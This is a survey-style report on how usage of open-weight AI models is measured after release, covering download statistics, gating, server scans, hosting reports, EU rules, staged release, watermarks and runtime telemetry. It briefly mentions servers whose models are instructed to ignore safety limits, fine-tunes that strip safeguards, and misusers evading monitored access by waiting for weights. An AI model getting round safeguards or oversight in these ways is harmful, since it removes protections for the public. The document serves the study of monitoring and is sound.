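# Proposals for Seeing How Open-Weight AI Models Are Used After Release

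## Why is it hard to see how an open-weight model is used?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The weights are billions of numbers that the developer (the organisation that trains the model) adjusts during training until the model gives useful output, then saves to files. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at the common precision of two bytes per weight, which fits on a laptop's drive. To produce an answer, a computer combines the user's text with the weights through many multiplications and additions, which it can do without a connection to the developer.

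The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, so every question passes through its systems, where it can count, read or refuse the question. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this for copies that others run on their own systems. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 security study by SentinelLABS, describes weights ending up in "stacks the releasing lab will never observe". Proposals for recovering some of this information fall into four groups: voluntary usage reporting built into the software that runs models locally, reporting duties for companies that host models, shared data for researchers, and surveys of users.

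### From release to use

Apertus 1.5, a Swiss language model with versions of 8 and 70 billion weights, was released in October 2026 in the usual way, through a model hub (a site from which people download weights). *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its release on Hugging Face, the dominant hub. Hugging Face's servers log each request for a file. According to the company's *Publisher Analytics*, each log entry includes the time, the model's name, the country and region, the software that made the request, and a scrambled form of the user's account name or internet address. Few developers see these entries. Download totals are public, and organisations on a paid plan get daily figures, but the request log is an add-on to a costlier plan.

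Volunteers and companies then modify the model and upload the result under their own names. They may quantise it (store each weight in fewer bits, so that it fits on a smaller machine), fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or merge it with another model. Apertus's Apache 2.0 licence permits all of this. Quantised versions and community builds of Apertus appeared early, because 15 outside organisations tested the weights a month before release. Downloads of a repackaged copy are counted on the repackager's page, not on the Apertus page. Copies shared over a company's internal network or on a memory stick don't appear in any download statistics.

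A person runs the model by loading its files into an inference runtime, software that reads the weights and produces answers, such as llama.cpp, Ollama or vLLM. On a private machine, the questions and answers stay in that machine's memory and in any history the user keeps. Nobody else learns that the model ran unless the runtime sends telemetry (usage data sent automatically to a remote server).

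Large models need more computing power than a personal computer provides. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Many people who want a model of that size therefore use an inference host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access to them. The host knows which account is using the model and how much text it processes, and it can keep the text itself. Xu, Turki and colleagues compared the speed of six such services for Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, and only one of the services was their own. What customers ask the other five stays with those services unless a contract provides otherwise.

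A user can also rent a machine from a compute provider and install the runtime on it. The provider then knows who is paying, for which hardware and for how many hours, but it doesn't usually know which model is running or what it is being used for.

Records exist at most of these stages, but different parties hold them, and none has to share them with the developer. The developer mostly receives what users choose to send. For example, people who ran the previous Apertus release reported that it broke down in long conversations, especially when they switched languages, a fault the team's benchmarks had not measured. Such reports are valuable, but they come only from people who notice a problem and make the effort to report it.

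### What is already visible

A model's download count is the most widely quoted sign of its use. Because a model's page may hold dozens of files, Hugging Face does not count every transfer. According to its *Models Download Stats*, it counts every request for one "query file" per model, by default a small settings file called config.json. This includes requests that only retrieve information about the file and don't download it. For models in GGUF, a self-contained file format popular for local use, every GGUF file counts, so copying a whole page with several versions of a model adds several downloads. The count can also be too low, because a program that fetches the weights but skips the settings file adds nothing, according to an answer on Hugging Face's forum to the question *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*

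Even a perfect count of downloads would not show how many people use a model or how often. Suppose a hospital downloads a model once and 3,000 staff consult it for a year, while a software firm's test server downloads the same model every night and never asks it a question. The hospital adds 1 to the count and the test server adds 365. In practice, vLLM's automatic tests download OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses.

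Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, have done the most thorough work on cleaning up these numbers. With access to Hugging Face's internal logs they assembled weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, some 2.2 billion in all, and they corrected the raw figures in three ways:

- They counted at most one download per user, per model, per day.
- They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the hub, but 97.6% of all downloads.
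- For their main results they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, because old models attract a steady stream of requests from software that nobody has updated.

Without the age limit, language and image models from before 2023 dominate the recent figures. The main trends hold under a stricter limit of six months.

Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese organisations drew 17.1% of downloads and American ones just under 16%, the first time China had led. Three accounts that mainly repackage other people's models for easier use together drew over 22%. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, while DeepSeek, the most downloaded original developer, had 9.6%. A developer who watches only the download counter on its own page will miss downloads of these repackaged copies. The researchers can attribute some of them to the original model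 by following the links from a modified version to its parent, but only where the uploader has named the parent.

The corrected measure is clearly better than the raw one, but it still does not measure use. In the model's first year, the hospital would still count once and the test server 365 times, because the daily rule keeps repeat downloads on different days. The researchers keep these deliberately, since repeated downloads are often the best available hint of continuing activity. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* says that downloads do not measure deployments or requests to a model, and treats them as a proxy for relative attention and reuse. The national shares are also based on where the uploading organisation has its headquarters, not where the downloaders are. Most downloads are not of the chatbots that policy debates are usually about. The median model downloaded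 in 2025 had only 406 million weights, and in a hand-checked sample of the most popular models, text generators made up about a fifth of that year's downloads.

A developer who gates a model can see who downloads it as well as how many times it is downloaded. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must agree to share their username and email address with the model's authors before they can download the files, and the authors can add questions to the form. Apertus 1.5 is gated so that its developer can record each downloader's agreement to the acceptable-use policy and send updates to deployers. This gives the developer a mailing list, which most developers lack. But the form records only what users intend when they download the model, not what they later do with it, and it covers only people who use the original page. The Apache licence does not require someone who uploads a copy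 to gate it. Gated models also accounted for only about 3.6% of downloads in 2025.

Public derivatives, the modified versions that people upload, reveal more about what a model is used for. Hugging Face keeps a "model tree" that links a model to its fine-tunes, merges and quantised copies. After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, people uploaded libraries of add-ons for particular artistic styles to the hub, which showed what many of its users wanted from it. But a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records has little reason to publish the result, and a person who uses a model unmodified leaves no derivative. Public discussion is even sparser. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected data on 1.12 million models and found comments or proposed changes on only 8.5% of them.

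Some developers also run a hosted service for their own open-weight model, and there they can see as much as the developer of a closed model can. They can count requests, study them and block abusive accounts. But it is hard to generalise from this usage, because people who choose the developer's service have accepted that the developer may see what they type, and some people run the model at home to avoid that.

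The remaining source is the internet scan. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but a common installation method opens it to the network, as do the instructions in many tutorials, and it requires no password. Anyone can then find the server by trying addresses one after another. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports daily scans of the whole of the older IPv4 address range for a year from February 2025, which requested each server's list of models and software version. The scans found 152,137 addresses in total, but only about 13,000 on an average day, and 26.4% of the addresses appeared on only one day. SentinelLABS, working with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days and saw 36% of them only once. The Hacker News (2026) reported the total of 175,000, which is probably something like ten times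 the number of servers open at any one time.

Scans show which models are installed on working machines, which download counts cannot do, but they don't show what people ask those models. The most frequently listed model in the data of Xu, Li and colleagues was smollm2:135m, which has only 135 million weights and was on about 6,400 servers a day by January 2026. It seems unlikely that so many people rely on it for serious work, and the researchers suspect that some of these servers are set up once and then left alone. An open server also lets any visitor install or delete models, so the list may not reflect its owner's choices. Finally, the data cover only servers left open to the internet, by carelessness or on purpose, so they exclude users who keep Ollama on its default settings and firms with a working firewall.

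### Four questions and four tests

"How is this model used?" runs together four questions that call for different data.

Counting requests or words produced would measure how much an open-weight model is used, without anyone reading the prompts. Downloads and scans give at best a rough ranking of models by use.

Finding out what a model is used for requires the content of requests, or at least a sorting of them into categories such as programming or companionship. Derivatives of the model offer hints, and scans of servers occasionally do too. For example, SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers where the model had standing instructions to ignore its safety limits.

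One difficulty is identifying the users, which could mean finding their country, industry or name, depending on who is asking. Gates and hub logs record some of this information about the people who download a model, but they may not be the people who use it. When scans find servers running a model, even the operator may be unknown. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks behind 16 to 19% of its observations, depending on the method.

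No source described so far measures the harm that results from a model's use, and better logs alone would not. A log can show that someone asked for a fraudulent email, but not whether a victim paid. The victim sees the email but cannot tell which model wrote it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report* that systematic data remain limited on how common and how severe AI-assisted scams, blackmail and similar abuses are. Their conclusion covers AI in general, including closed models whose developers hold full logs.

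Four tests help in judging any proposal to see more of how a model is used. The first is coverage, the share of the model's total use that a source of information covers. Coverage is hard to calculate for open-weight models because nobody knows the total. A host may know that it handled a billion requests last month but not whether that was half of the model's use or a hundredth.

Second, usage data can be collected at different levels of detail. A monthly total, a breakdown by task and a full transcript are useful for answering different questions, and more detailed data leaves the user with less privacy.

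The third is selection bias, the error that arises when the people observed differ from those who are not. If a source covers a share *c* of all use, and abuse makes up a fraction *a* of that share and a fraction *b* of the rest, the true rate of abuse is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*. For example, if a source covers 20% of use, and the rate of abuse is 1% in that portion and 3% in the other 80%, the true rate is 2.6%. The source's own data would not reveal the error, and collecting more of the same data does not help unless it includes the people who were missing.

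The last test is ease of avoidance, meaning how much effort it takes to stay out of view on purpose. This differs from selection bias, which can leave out users who simply never opened a settings menu. Getting past a download gate may only require finding an ungated copy, while avoiding every inference host requires buying or renting suitable hardware and knowing how to run it. The test matters most for the question of harm, because people who plan to do damage have the strongest reason to make that effort.

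## What do governments, developers and researchers ask for after release?

In 2024 the US government considered whether to restrict the publication of powerful models' weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, opposed restrictions for the time being. According to its *Recommendations*, there was not enough evidence about the added risk of open weights either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A ban would have made that evidence harder to collect, because fewer outsiders could have studied the models. NTIA therefore recommended that the government allow release and monitor what followed.

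NTIA proposed that officials keep a portfolio of possible harms, including unlikely ones. Each harm would have at least one leading indicator (a measurement that changes before the harm occurs), a threshold for that indicator, and a set of policies to consider once the indicator reached it. Most of the indicators NTIA discussed concern what models can do. It paid particular attention to the "policymaking runway", the time open-weight models take to match a new ability of the leading closed ones, which anyone can estimate by testing both kinds of model. NTIA was less specific about how to track use. It named the breadth of a system's adoption as a possible indicator and wanted more transparency about downstream uses, compelled if necessary, but it did not say whose records the figures would come from.

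NTIA's advice was not binding, and the policy behind it soon changed. NTIA had written its report under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes. NTIA had also conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the relevant risks, and later federal work suggests that tracking open-weight models is still an unsolved problem.

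### What public bodies and their advisers ask for now

That later work, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. It groups the difficulties by type of monitoring. Under "large-scale impacts", it lists the downstream effects of open-weight models as a barrier, its term for a known obstacle to good monitoring. One participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

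The entry is one paragraph long and proposes no remedy, since the publication documents challenges and sets no requirements. Participants had not agreed on who should do the monitoring. Two of their other complaints were that practitioners make too little use of telemetry and know too little about who their users are, which matters more when those users are children or doctors. These complaints may not carry over to open-weight models, because they seem to come from people whose systems already send them data. The developer of a model running on a stranger's laptop receives no data to analyse.

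Writing in June 2025 at the request of California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues suggest gathering data from the companies that distribute models. Model hubs would count downloads, inference hosts would count queries or users, and both could publish periodic reports on how the economy is adopting the models. They chose these companies because the developer of an open model may be badly placed to track its impact. They also cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on transparency. The average score for downstream impact was 15%, the lowest of any area. The index included closed developers such as Anthropic, so the lack of information about use is partly due to developers choosing not to share it. Bommasani and colleagues don't specify how often the reports should appear, how large a host must be before it has to report, or whether reporting should be compulsory.

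*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* makes a similar request. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, wrote the document after a workshop with the code-sharing company GitHub in April 2024. The Partnership asks inference hosts to monitor use directly, and suggests that hosts, more than developers, should consider publishing aggregated usage statistics and data on violations of their rules. It concedes that monitoring "may be infeasible" for models that people run on their own machines. It adds that nobody knows how far users prefer cloud services to running models locally, so the share of use that the hosts' reports would cover is unknown.

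Official bodies in Britain and China have addressed the same intermediaries. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) summarise both positions in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. By their account, an August 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, treats distribution platforms and downstream deployers as "the main remaining levers" once a developer has released the weights. These intermediaries would take over checking customers' identities and monitoring usage. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, asks developers and open-source communities to agree shared rules for disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying security obligations. As summarised, these are mostly duties to inform users, and nobody is required to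 collect information from them.

Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and at Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. Their own framework accepts that the developer cannot watch use directly and turns to three indirect signals:

- patterns of abuse on comparable closed models, whose developers do have logs
- technical monitoring of modified versions that people have uploaded publicly
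- shared systems for early warning and for responding to incidents

Evidence from closed models is the easiest of these to collect in quantity but also the least reliable. Selection bias is likely to be strong, because the evidence leaves out everyone who runs a model at home to avoid being watched. Logs from closed models can therefore suggest which kinds of misuse to look for, but they are a poor guide to how common each kind is among open-weight users. Tse and colleagues likewise write that the signals can reveal classes of misuse but do not close the gap in visibility.

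They also describe hubs and inference hosts as the places where oversight happens, but add that a modified model often loses the original's use restrictions when someone re-uploads it. They do not specify what a host should record or who should receive the record.

### What the EU Code expects of a developer that does not host

European law comes closer to an obligation. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced models on the market. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. The chairs who led the drafting call it a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Developers may show compliance by other means, and the European Commission plans to start enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the same site's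 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a developer that signs promises "appropriate" post-market monitoring, which means monitoring a model once it is available. The main aims are to learn whether the model's systemic risk might have become unacceptable and whether the developer needs to update the risk report it sends to the EU's AI Office. The developer must gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (what its setting allows it to do) or effects, and must consider a list of eleven example methods. If it provides or deploys AI systems built on its model, it must also monitor the model within those systems.

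A developer that publishes weights but runs no service has no obligations under the third part. The first two parts still apply, but the measure makes none of the eleven methods compulsory and does not require the developer to obtain records from companies that host the model.

Most of the methods work even if the developer doesn't host the model. The developer can collect feedback from users, open a channel for anonymous reports, pay people who find flaws, consult people the model affects, or support outside research. It can search software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use, and it can gather information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. The exception is logging and analysing the model's inputs and outputs with techniques that protect privacy, because a developer has no access to them on other people's machines. It could still look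 for traces of its model in text or images that reach the public.

On a plain reading, the developer of a model available only as a download could probably satisfy Measure 3.5 by keeping an inbox, reading forums and working with researchers, though the AI Office might take a stricter view of what is "appropriate" for a dangerous model. Even done well, this kind of monitoring finds individual cases but doesn't show how common they are. Forty complaints would indicate a far higher rate of problems if the model had 1,000 users than if it had 10 million.

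Another part of the Code requires more information than such monitoring can supply. The risk report must describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used" and explain the developer's uncertainties and assumptions about use. For an open-weight model, much of that section will have to be assumptions. Separate duties to report serious incidents also depend on someone telling the developer that an incident has happened.

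### What developers admit and what they leave out

Developers agree that the problem exists. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, write that after release a developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace an instance of misuse to its source. They add that Meta acknowledges in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* that methods for monitoring open-weight models are underdeveloped. These admissions are credible, but they also serve developers' interests, because it is hard to blame a developer for failing to stop misuse it cannot see.

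The documents that accompany new models contain much less on the subject. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) checked the technical reports of 16 model families for five kinds of safeguard that remain relevant when the weights are public. They chose the most downloaded model from each of the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads in October 2025, counting only organisations that had released a general-purpose language model that year: Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5. They added six image and video generators that earlier researchers had linked to deepfakes: Stable Diffusion 1.x, FLUX, Wan2.x, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video.

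Two of the five safeguards concern visibility. Staged deployment widens access step by step before full release, and provenance tools help people recognise a model or its descendants later. None of the 16 reports mentioned either, while six of the ten language-model reports covered the choice of safe training data at least briefly. Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean "not implemented". A developer might have good reason not to disclose a hidden mark, since publicity would help people remove it. Still, the absence of both safeguards from all 16 reports suggests that in 2025 developers did not think they had to account for following a model after release.

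Provenance tools include output watermarks, fingerprints and weight comparisons. An output watermark is a statistical pattern in words or pixels that a detector can pick up. Software that runs alongside the model usually adds it, and a user who controls that software can switch it off, so researchers have tried to build watermarks into the weights. A fingerprint identifies the model by its behaviour. For example, a developer could train its model to give an odd answer to a secret question, then ask an online service that question to find out whether the service runs a copy. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to infer whether one model descends from the other.

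All of these methods help identify which model somebody has found, but none of them counts requests. Detectors can't check text that stays in a private conversation, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that current output watermarks can become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (deleting some of the weights), most of which are routine for users of open-weight models. Comparing weights seems the most useful method for measurement, because it could match a repackaged model to its original when the uploader hasn't named the parent. However, mapping all of Hugging Face this way would currently take millions of pairwise comparisons.

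### Watching before the weights go out

The main alternative is for the developer to observe use before releasing the weights. The developer first offers the model through its own servers and studies what people do with it, then publishes the weights if the results are reassuring. The EU Code lists this among its examples of safety measures, and the Partnership on AI recommends it for models with new and untested abilities.

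Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, has described the stages of release in the most detail. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes giving defenders, such as security teams, early access to find weaknesses and repair their systems. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers can examine its internals. Before full release, the public gets monitored access so that the company can look for kinds of misuse that might appear without its controls. The stages need not end with the release of the weights. The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

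Z.AI also staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the model's potential for both harmful and beneficial use, and first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings. It then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. The technical report for GLM-4.5, published a year earlier, did not mention a staged release.

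During the monitored stage, every request passes through the developer's servers, giving it complete coverage that no other source offers. But users know that the provider can read their requests and close their accounts, so anyone planning serious harm has reason to wait for the weights if they expect a release. The model also changes after release, as people strip out its safeguards, train it on new material and connect it to tools that did not exist during the monitored stage.

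Hosted fine-tuning narrows this last difference, because it lets the developer see how people modify the model. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using it as a step towards release would not normally want to block harmful training data, since the purpose is to observe realistic misuse. But the developer can no longer see what users do once they take the weights elsewhere. Suppose 1% of requests during the trial seek help with fraud, and after publication the share on the developer's service falls to 0.2%. The fraudsters may have given up or moved to their own machines, and the service's logs would look the same in both cases.

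A developer could still see how its model is used by releasing only part of it. Casper and colleagues call this split deployment. Some of the model's layers stay on the developer's servers, so every answer requires a connection. This makes the model slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Users also cannot run the model independently, so it is not an open-weight release.

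### How the requests match the four proposals

Reporting by companies that host models has the most support and the clearest outline. Bommasani and colleagues name the units to count, and the Partnership on AI adds violations of the host's rules. Before hosts could do this, someone would still have to define "user" and "query" consistently across companies, decide who receives the figures, and specify how a host should label a modified model.

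Requests for shared research data are more general. The EU Code includes supporting outside study of a model among its eleven methods, and participants in the NIST workshops wanted more information shared between companies and with the public. Neither document specifies which records a shared dataset would hold, what its keepers would remove, or who could apply to use it. Rao and colleagues relay a warning from the Partnership on AI that logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent.

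Surveys appear mostly as items in lists. The EU Code includes them among the ways to study a model's effects on people but does not suggest whom to survey or what to ask. Surveys could supply the adoption figures that NTIA wanted, including figures for people who run models at home. Participants at the NIST workshops discussed pop-up questionnaires, and one expected that only unhappy users would respond.

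Usage reporting built into local software has the weakest backing. The NIST participants' interest in telemetry and the EU Code's mention of privacy-preserving logging lend it some support, but neither is a request for llama.cpp or Ollama to report how people use a model. None of these bodies has specified which programs would send reports, what the reports would contain, who would receive them, or why users would turn reporting on.

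## What does software for running models report today?

Several programs that run open-weight models already send usage reports. Most of those built for servers do so unless the operator turns reporting off, and their reports describe the machine and its settings in detail. Desktop apps send much less. Among the programs below, only GPT4All collected what people typed to a model, and only from volunteers.

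### What vLLM sends

vLLM is a runtime that companies and researchers use mainly on servers. It reports to the vLLM project by default, and an operator can stop it by changing a setting or creating an empty file with a particular name. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* includes a sample report from 28 March 2024. These are the most informative fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
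| uuid | a long random code | ID for this run of the program |
| provider | GCP | the machine is in Google's cloud |
| num_cpu, total_memory | 24; 101,261,135,872 | processor count and memory in bytes |
| gpu_count, gpu_type | 2; NVIDIA L4 | two mid-range graphics cards |
| model_architecture | OPTForCausalLM | the design of the model |
| vllm_version | 0.3.2+cu123 | version of the software |
| context | LLM_CLASS | another program called vLLM directly, without a web server |
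| dtype, quantization | float16; null | two bytes per weight, not quantised |
| tensor_parallel_size | 1 | vLLM did not split the model across cards |
| enable_lora | false | vLLM was not set up to load LoRA add-ons (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) |

No field holds a prompt, an answer, the model's name or a count of requests.

An analyst can still learn more by combining fields. The model ran on one of the two cards, because vLLM did not split it. Another setting let vLLM use 90% of that card's memory, or about 21 GB, so at two bytes per weight the model had at most about 10.6 billion weights. The sample is also labeled "production", but vLLM copies that label from a setting on the machine, so it doesn't prove that anyone relied on the answers. The run may well have been a test, since the model belongs to OPT, an old family that vLLM's automatic tests also download.

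According to its source code, vLLM follows the first report with a shorter message every ten minutes until the program stops. Each message repeats the random ID, so an analyst can add up running time. A server that sends 144 of these has run for a day. With two cards, that makes 48 GPU hours (hours of graphics-card time), although in the sample only half of those hours would have gone into running the model. An idle server sends the same messages as a busy one. vLLM also creates a new ID whenever it starts, so a server that restarts every night looks like 30 servers over a month. An analyst could try to link the restarts by matching the exact memory size and processor type, but many rented cloud machines are identical.

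These reports produce useful statistics. In its review of 2024, vLLM (2025) announced that GPU hours had grown about tenfold in six months and that more than 20% of deployments used quantisation. It also charted use by architecture and by hardware maker. The tenfold growth could have come from more servers, bigger servers or servers left on for longer, and it doesn't show that people asked ten times as many questions. Outsiders can't easily check which of these explains the growth, because they see only summaries. An older version of vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* promised to release the data publicly, while the current version promises only a cleaned and aggregated subset.

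The architecture field is the main problem for a developer who wants to follow one particular model. An architecture is the design of a model's calculations, and vLLM supports models by architecture instead of one by one. Red Hat (2026) explains that Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B both use the architecture LlamaForCausalLM, and that other publishers can build their own models on it. vLLM would normally report the same architecture for the original Llama and for a copy fine-tuned to ignore its safety limits. An analyst could therefore estimate how much running time goes to Llama-type models, but not how much goes to Meta's own releases.

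Some of these gaps would be easy to close. vLLM already tracks the number of requests in progress and the size and timing of each one, and shows these figures to the server's operator. Its reporting code also has a function for adding new values to the ten-minute messages. Sending a request count to the project would therefore take little new code, and the main obstacle is whether operators would accept it. Since the sample, vLLM has also started reporting several settings, including whether the machine fetches its models from ModelScope, a Chinese model hub.

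An operator may also have more than one reporting system. LMCache, an add-on for vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, sends its own reports by default, according to LMCache's *Usage Stats Collection*.

### Tools from NVIDIA and Hugging Face

TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's runtime for its own graphics cards, sends telemetry unless the user turns it off, and it reports far more settings than vLLM does. NVIDIA's *Telemetry* reference lists 234 configuration fields for one way of running a model and 260 for another. Nearly all of them concern performance, such as how many requests to process together or how to divide memory.

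NVIDIA limits these fields to numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from fixed lists. This excludes free text such as file paths and model names, which might contain the name of a customer or secret project. NVIDIA builds the public reference from the same list that limits the software, so users can check in advance which settings the software might send.

Some of the fixed choices still reveal the type of model. One field records the "reasoning parser", the code that separates a model's reasoning from its final answer. Model families format their reasoning differently, so the permitted values include "deepseek-r1", "gemma4" and "kimi_k2". A report with "gemma4" probably comes from a machine running Google's Gemma 4 or a model derived from it. But the field is optional, and it can also be set to "auto", which doesn't identify a model family. A second field distinguishes servers answering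 requests from benchmark and evaluation runs, which helps keep test machines from inflating the figures.

NeMo, NVIDIA's collection of tools for building AI applications, comes closer to measuring use. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Privacy* describes reporting to the company that is on unless users turn it off and that varies by tool. Data Designer, which generates artificial datasets, reports the names of the models it uses and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) going in and out. Safe Synthesizer reports the base model, token counts and the type of graphics card. NVIDIA says it may publish aggregates, including total token counts and each model's share of usage.

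Such figures would show how much people use each model within these tools, but they would be a poor guide to use elsewhere. Generating a large dataset can use millions of tokens without anyone reading the output, so a model popular for that job could look more important than one that thousands of people consult every day. NeMo's tools can also call models on outside services, including closed models, so the totals would not be limited to open-weight models running locally.

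NeMo Evaluator, another NeMo tool, runs benchmarks on models and lets users choose how much to reveal through three levels in NVIDIA's *Telemetry* settings. Level 0 sends nothing, level 1 sends the benchmark's name and how long it took but not the model's name, and level 2, the default, also sends the model's name. This is a useful precedent because someone testing an unreleased model can hide its identity and still have the test counted.

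NeMo Guardrails, a library that checks a model's inputs and outputs, has the most direct connection to safety. Its reports list which built-in protections are switched on, such as jailbreak detection (spotting attempts to talk a model out of its rules). According to NVIDIA's *Telemetry* documentation for the library, the reports exclude prompts, model names, token counts and measurements of individual requests. NVIDIA can therefore learn how many deployments use jailbreak detection, but not how often it detects an attempt. People who install such a library are also unlikely to be the users of most concern.

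Hugging Face's TRL, a library for fine-tuning models, reports on modification. It sends Hugging Face one message whenever a user sets up a training run, unless the user opts out. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*, the message includes the training method, the model's architecture, the type of graphics card and how the user loaded the training data, for example from the hub or from files. An earlier Hugging Face list did not include how the data was loaded, so this set of fields has grown too. TRL never sends the names of models or datasets.

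These messages capture private fine-tuning, which leaves no public derivative and so doesn't appear in a hub's model tree. They show which type of model people are adapting, such as Qwen, and by which method, but not whether the purpose was to improve medical advice or to remove safeguards. A run that fails after a minute also counts the same as one that produces a finished model.

TRL's reports make unusual users harder to single out than vLLM's do. TRL names an architecture only if it is on a public list and otherwise sends "other". It reports the size of a training job as one of four ranges, the largest being 65 or more processes. vLLM reports the amount of memory in the machine to the exact byte. Hugging Face acknowledges that its server, like any server, can see the sender's internet address. An "anonymous" report therefore still gives the collector a clue to the sender's location, even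 if the collector doesn't store the address.

### Desktop apps

People who run models on their own computers mostly use other software, which its makers promote as private. llama.cpp, the open-source engine inside many desktop apps, has historically had no telemetry, but Hugging Face can still log the download when llama.cpp fetches a model from it.

Ollama collects somewhat more. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) rules out access to prompts and answers that stay on the user's device, but allows the company to collect the app's version, request counts and information about model downloads. The policy doesn't make clear whether the request counts include local requests or only those sent to Ollama's cloud service. If they include local requests, Ollama may hold one of the better measures of how much people use models locally. The policy mentions no setting for turning this collection off. A blog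 post, *Ollama Enshittification* (2025), had already criticized the lack of a simple offline switch after users noticed unexpected network traffic, which Ollama's maintainers attributed to update checks.

According to LM Studio's policy (2026), the app contacts the company behind it, Element Labs, when it checks for updates, when someone searches for or downloads a model, and when someone pays for and uses cloud features. Each update check automatically sends the app's version, the operating system and an internet address, although the company describes the app as having no telemetry. Element Labs uses these checks to learn what hardware and software its users have. It also uses searches and downloads to measure which models are popular, with the usual limits of download counts. The policy offers no separate opt-out for update checks.

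Jan is the only one of these apps with a clear opt-in. On first launch, it asks whether the user will allow tracking, and Jan's *Privacy Policy* (2025) says the app sends no data until the user agrees. The maker, Menlo Research, then uses a random ID for each user to count daily active users and how many keep returning. An analytics company, PostHog, processes the data within the European Union. Jan doesn't record which models people use or how long their conversations are. Previously, it logged only one event, when the app opened, along with the app's version. A December 2024 release added the choice to opt in or out, according to Jan (2024).

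### GPT4All and its datalake

GPT4All, a desktop app from the American company Nomic AI, let users send their conversations to a shared store that Nomic called a datalake. Sharing was off by default, and Nomic presented it as a way to take part in the "democratic process" of training a language model.

According to Nomic AI's *gpt4all datalake*, the app sent each contribution in a fixed format to Nomic's server, which ran some integrity checks and saved it in the store. The server then converted the contributions into compact files, sorted by day, and Nomic promised automatic snapshots of the raw data. Anyone who obtained a snapshot could have studied what contributors asked, which none of the other programs allows.

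The app's developers widened the collection in May 2023. *Changes the datalake feature so all conversations are captured when opted-in* (Treat, 2023) made the app send the conversation each time the model finished an answer, if the user had opted in. A chat with ten answers would therefore produce ten submissions, each longer than the last, and an analyst would have to remove the repeats before counting anything.

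The datalake shows that a local app can send full conversations with the user's agreement, so it is a precedent for the technical side of voluntary reporting. It is a weaker precedent for measuring how people use GPT4All. Such an estimate depends heavily on whether contributors resemble other users, and someone who has just typed in a medical problem or a client's contract has good reason to keep sharing off. This resemblance didn't matter much for Nomic's purpose, which was to collect material for training better models.

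### A ladder of detail

These examples suggest a ladder with five rungs, from the least detailed report to the most:

1. A count of installations shows how many copies of a program are active. Jan's user count is an example. It gives a very rough idea of how much people run models in general, but can't be broken down by model.
2. The exact model, identified by a hash of its file, shows how many machines run a particular version. This is a better guide to use than downloads are, though a machine that loads a model may hardly use it.
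3. The amount of use, in requests or tokens, answers the question of how much people use a model. Data Designer reports this today.
4. The category of task, such as programming or translation, gives a broad answer to what people use the model for.
5. The full text gives a detailed answer to the same question and may reveal who the user is. It can also show that someone tried to get harmful help. GPT4All's contributors shared at this level.

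No rung is designed to identify the users. The collector learns about them mainly from information that accompanies the report, such as an internet address or the name of a cloud provider. That may be enough for a rough count by country, but a server in Google's cloud could be used by a hospital, a student or a company on another continent.
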